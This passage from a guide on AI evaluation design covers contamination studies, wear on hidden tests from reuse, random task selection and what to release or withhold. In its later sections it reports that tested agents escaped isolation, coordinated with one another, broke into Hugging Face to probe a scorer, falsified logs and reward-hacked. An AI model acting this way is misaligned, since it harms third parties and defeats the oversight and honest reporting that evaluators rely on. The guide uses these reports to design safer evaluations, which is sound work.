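| Wang and colleagues | Answers on the web, during the test | Up to 4% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Reworded tasks, as 4 in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples | 10–11 points on MuSR, a reasoning test, for tasks with no duplicate in the training data |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Exact copies of the MATH test set, in pretraining | Little up to 10 copies, near-perfect scores at about 100 |
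| Kocyigit and Yildirim | Five exact copies of two test sets, early in extended pretraining | Close to zero after pretraining, usually 2–4% after further training |

The formula helps explain why a large leak can have a small effect. On MedMCQA, a medical test, the agent that Wang and colleagues studied most closely reached a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. It answered about 95% of these correctly, and about 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, the leak added about 2.5 percentage points to the agent's score. The number of leaks also depends on the agent. On MedQA, another medical test, the same agent found the answer for under 3% of questions, while Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

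Spiesberger and colleagues' result is the most worrying for builders of environments, because the gain extended to tasks that had not leaked. A builder who publishes half of a task set and holds back the rest may see scores rise on both halves. The gain mostly did not extend to other tests of similar skills. However, their search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so they wrote some and added them at a rate estimated from the training data. The gain of 10–11 points is therefore the possible effect of such a leak, not an estimate of how far published MuSR scores are inflated. The related test they used for comparison was also so hard that the model scored near chance, so it is a weak check on transfer.

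The models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had only memorised text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost nothing. These models had at most 344 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current ones. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes much of the disagreement between studies to model size and the test's share of the training data.

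Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment shows that whether a group detects contamination can depend on when it checks. They trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, and the contaminated models' data included test items within the first 2 billion. By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated models scored higher again. A group that looked for contamination only before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would have missed it. The gap of 2–4 points is not much larger than the differences between training runs described earlier, which the published error bars leave out, but it appeared in nearly every model and on both tests. After reinforcement learning, part of the gain carried over to tests that had not leaked, so it was not all overestimation.

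### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

A test can lose its value even if nobody sees a single task, because every published score reveals something about it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a bound on the error of a score. If a developer chooses *k* submissions before seeing any results, and the server scores each on the same *n* independent tasks, then with 95% probability every score is within

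ε = √(ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*))

of the submission's true success rate. For 500 tasks, ε is 6.1 points for one submission and 10.3 points for 1,000. A thousandfold increase in use does not even double the possible error.

The guarantee fails once developers use earlier scores to choose the next submission. For example, suppose a developer submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test with 500 yes-or-no questions. Most sheets score between 46% and 54%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets. This final sheet will score about 87%, although the developer has learned nothing that would help with a new question. The error is 37 points, well above the formula's 10.3-point limit for submissions fixed in advance.

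Agent developers rarely do this deliberately, but choosing between versions has the same effect, though milder. If 20 harnesses each have a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, the best will score about 54% by luck. If a developer keeps that harness, makes 20 variants of it and tests again, luck will raise the best score further each time.

Two methods from 2015 limit the damage. In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, the server compares a submission's score on public practice data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the practice score, which reveals almost nothing new. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. With the Ladder, the developer in the example with random sheets would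 learn very little from most submissions. A small group can get much of the benefit by limiting the number of submissions, rounding the scores, withholding results for individual tasks, and publishing how many times each developer has used the test.

### Choosing the tasks at random

These methods protect a fixed list of tasks but do not stop a developer from learning which kinds of task the list contains and neglecting everything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) analyses this as a game. Let *f*(θ) be the score of model θ on task *f*, and μ(*f*) the importance of that task in real use. Society wants the model with the highest total score weighted by importance, Σ μ(*f*) *f*(θ). The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer may know others.

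If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, a developer who wants a high score has no reason to improve anything outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list that omits some tasks can guarantee the best model for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it. A developer who overestimates the evaluator will also prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is then at most 4*B* × TV(μ, π). Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task, π is the developer's belief about what the test contains, and TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far π is from μ.

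A score based on one task is very noisy, so a practical test has to draw several. But each task drawn reveals more of the list to the developer. After *t* rounds of *k* tasks from a universe of *F* tasks, the bound on the loss becomes 4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *F*). Since the loss can never exceed *B*, this bound is uninformative once the number of tasks drawn, *kt*, reaches *F*/3. The table applies the formulas to 400 pass-or-fail tasks, all on the evaluator's list, and a model that solves half of them.

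| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | Round in which the guarantee becomes empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 134th |
| 8 | 17.5 points | 17th |
| 32 | 8.5 points | 5th |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 2nd |

The solution is to keep correcting the list of tasks, for instance by adding tasks whenever users report a failure that the test did not predict. In simulations based on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the loss grew steadily without such corrections, but with them it rose and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the list, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. HELM, for example, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

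The theory depends heavily on the developer's beliefs, which nobody can observe. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only English requests will specialise in those from the start. Random draws also make a test harder to audit. Scores are harder to compare if different models receive different draws, so an evaluator should draw once per round and give every model the same tasks.

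### Six ways to share part of an environment

| Arrangement | Protects against | Costs | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code, hidden tasks | Test tasks in training data or search results | Outsiders can't find defective tasks | Tuning to a known type of task |
| Generated tasks | Memorised answers | Testing the generator; a narrow range of tasks | Practice on the generator |
| Scheduled replacement | Leaks that build up over time | Writing new tasks and rerunning old models | Leaks between replacements |
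| Marker strings | Accidental use in training | Almost nothing | Reworded copies, and developers who ignore the marker |
| Scoring on the evaluator's server | Copying of answers and verifiers | Running the server; submitters have to trust it | Learning from repeated scores |
| Trusted outside access | Unseen faults and conflicts of interest | Staff time, security and legal agreements | Dependence on the owner's permission |

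Hiding part of a task set makes the score less precise. If a builder with 500 tasks publishes half of them, the Hoeffding bound for one submission to the hidden half rises from 6.1 to 8.6 points. But the builder can then check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the two halves. This comparison can reliably detect small leaks only if the task set is large. With one attempt per task, the builder needs nearly 1,600 tasks in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

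Running a hidden task on a commercial model also reveals it to the provider, which receives the full text with every request and could store it. SEAL therefore blocks models that may have seen its prompts. The US standards institute NIST avoids the problem in its face recognition tests by having companies submit their software, which it runs on secret images. An evaluator can do the same with open-weight models. For hosted models, the evaluator must either get the provider to agree not to keep the prompts or use each task only once.

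Generated tasks protect well against the kind of memorisation Schaeffer and colleagues found, since changing the numbers made a memorised solution useless. They protect less well against the gains Spiesberger and colleagues measured, which came from practice on similar tasks. If the generator is public, a developer can use it to produce a million training tasks. Keeping the test's seeds secret prevents a model from seeing the exact test tasks, but a high score may still reflect skill with that one template.

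A marker string, or "canary", is a unique piece of text that the builder puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and drop the files that contain it. A model that can complete the string from its first few characters has probably trained on those files. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, the public Terminal-Bench site marks its tasks and leaderboard data this way. But a user who posts a solution on a blog will probably not copy the marker, and the marker does not stop a model from finding the files through a web search during the test.

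Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore also relies on replacing tasks. Besides the two tasks with public solutions, it removed two that had become so easy that they no longer separated current models, two that made models refuse, and two that had unresolved faults or did not run on every platform. The maintainers discuss reports and repairs in public, which lets others easily check their decisions but also puts more information about the tasks online. Removing a task after someone notices a public solution does not correct earlier scores or deal with solutions that nobody has noticed.

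### A partial release and trusted reviewers

In April 2026 OpenAI released the scoring code and most of the datasets for its tests of "monitorability", which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning (Guan, Wang et al., 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It withheld tests that rely on private or restricted data. The release includes a demonstration program, which OpenAI does not intend to maintain, but the program only simulates the replies of the model and the monitor, so other groups have to supply their own harness.

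When a group releases only some of its tasks, people may compare a score on those tasks with an older score on the full set. To prevent this, Guan and colleagues published GPT-5.4's results on the released tasks separately, so other developers have a matching baseline. Any group that withholds tasks should do the same.

The release also corrected a fault in the original scoring. Some of the tests measure whether a change to the prompt, such as a hint, makes a behaviour more common. The old method kept every problem on which the behaviour appeared to increase, so when the change had no real effect, it still kept about half of the problems by chance. The new method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether to keep a problem and the other 40% to score it. No sample does both, which is the same principle that protects a hidden test. With the new method, an apparent drop in monitorability late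 in one training run turned out to rest on too few valid problems to report.

Trusted access lets a few outsiders see material that is hidden from the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can help confirm developers' safety claims and add independence. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to report the claim each test supports, the harness and budget, and how they checked for contamination, reward hacking and broken tasks. Since GPT-5, it has also given its models' reasoning records to two evaluation groups, METR and Apollo.

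Reading the records of an agent's attempts can change a result. METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After people read the attempts and excluded successes that came from reward hacking, it fell to about 6. A private test that returned only a score would have produced the higher figure.

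Trusted reviewers still depend on the company that gives them access. When METR investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI decided the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses these terms and the only kind of support METR accepted, free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that METR's wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls, though METR stands by its conclusions. These disclosures let readers decide how much weight to give the findings.

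### Keeping the grader out of reach

The incident that METR investigated is directly relevant to hidden graders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

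A secret grader can become a target for the agents it scores. It should run in its own container, start only after the episode has ended, and be unreachable from the agent's sandbox. Publishing the scoring rule in general terms might give agents less reason to investigate the grader, but it would also tell a dishonest agent what a good attempt should look like.

Agents that share any network service, even one that only supplies software packages, may be able to use it to exchange messages or reach other machines. The safest default is to give agents no network access, as in RSIGym's offline run, and to provide a separate read-only copy of whatever the task needs. Logs should also be kept outside the sandbox, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined.

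Outside evaluators need the same protection. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models at two of its testing partners had acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. A group should check an outside evaluator's isolation before giving it access to a hidden test or an unreleased model.

### What to release, delay or withhold

A group that builds an environment only for training can publish nearly everything, since nobody will treat a score on it as a measure of ability on unseen tasks. The table is for a group that also wants to use the environment to test models.

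| Component | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, harness and general scoring code | Release | Others need it to repeat results and find faults |
| Container images and configurations | Release | Check first that they contain no test answers |
| Description of what the test measures | Release | Readers need it to judge whether the score supports the claim |
| Practice tasks, with verifiers and solutions | Release | Add a marker string to every file |
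| Test tasks and their verifiers | Withhold while in use | Let a trusted reviewer inspect them; publish them when new tasks replace them |
| Reference solutions to test tasks | Withhold while in use | A public solution can end a task's useful life |
| Seeds for generated tests | Delay | Publish them after the round, and use new ones for the next |
| Partner agents for a final multi-agent test | Delay | Developers could otherwise train against them |
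| Alignment scenarios with planted shortcuts | Release examples, delay the rest | Models may come to recognise published scenarios |
| Rollouts from practice tasks | Release | Others can rescore them and look for reward hacking |
| Rollouts from test tasks | Delay | They contain the tasks; show them to trusted reviewers in the meantime |
| Overall scores, error counts and number of submissions | Release | Readers need them to judge how worn the test is |
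| Results for individual test tasks | Delay | They speed up tuning to the hidden test |
| Personal data and restricted material | Withhold | Publish separate scores for the part that others can run |
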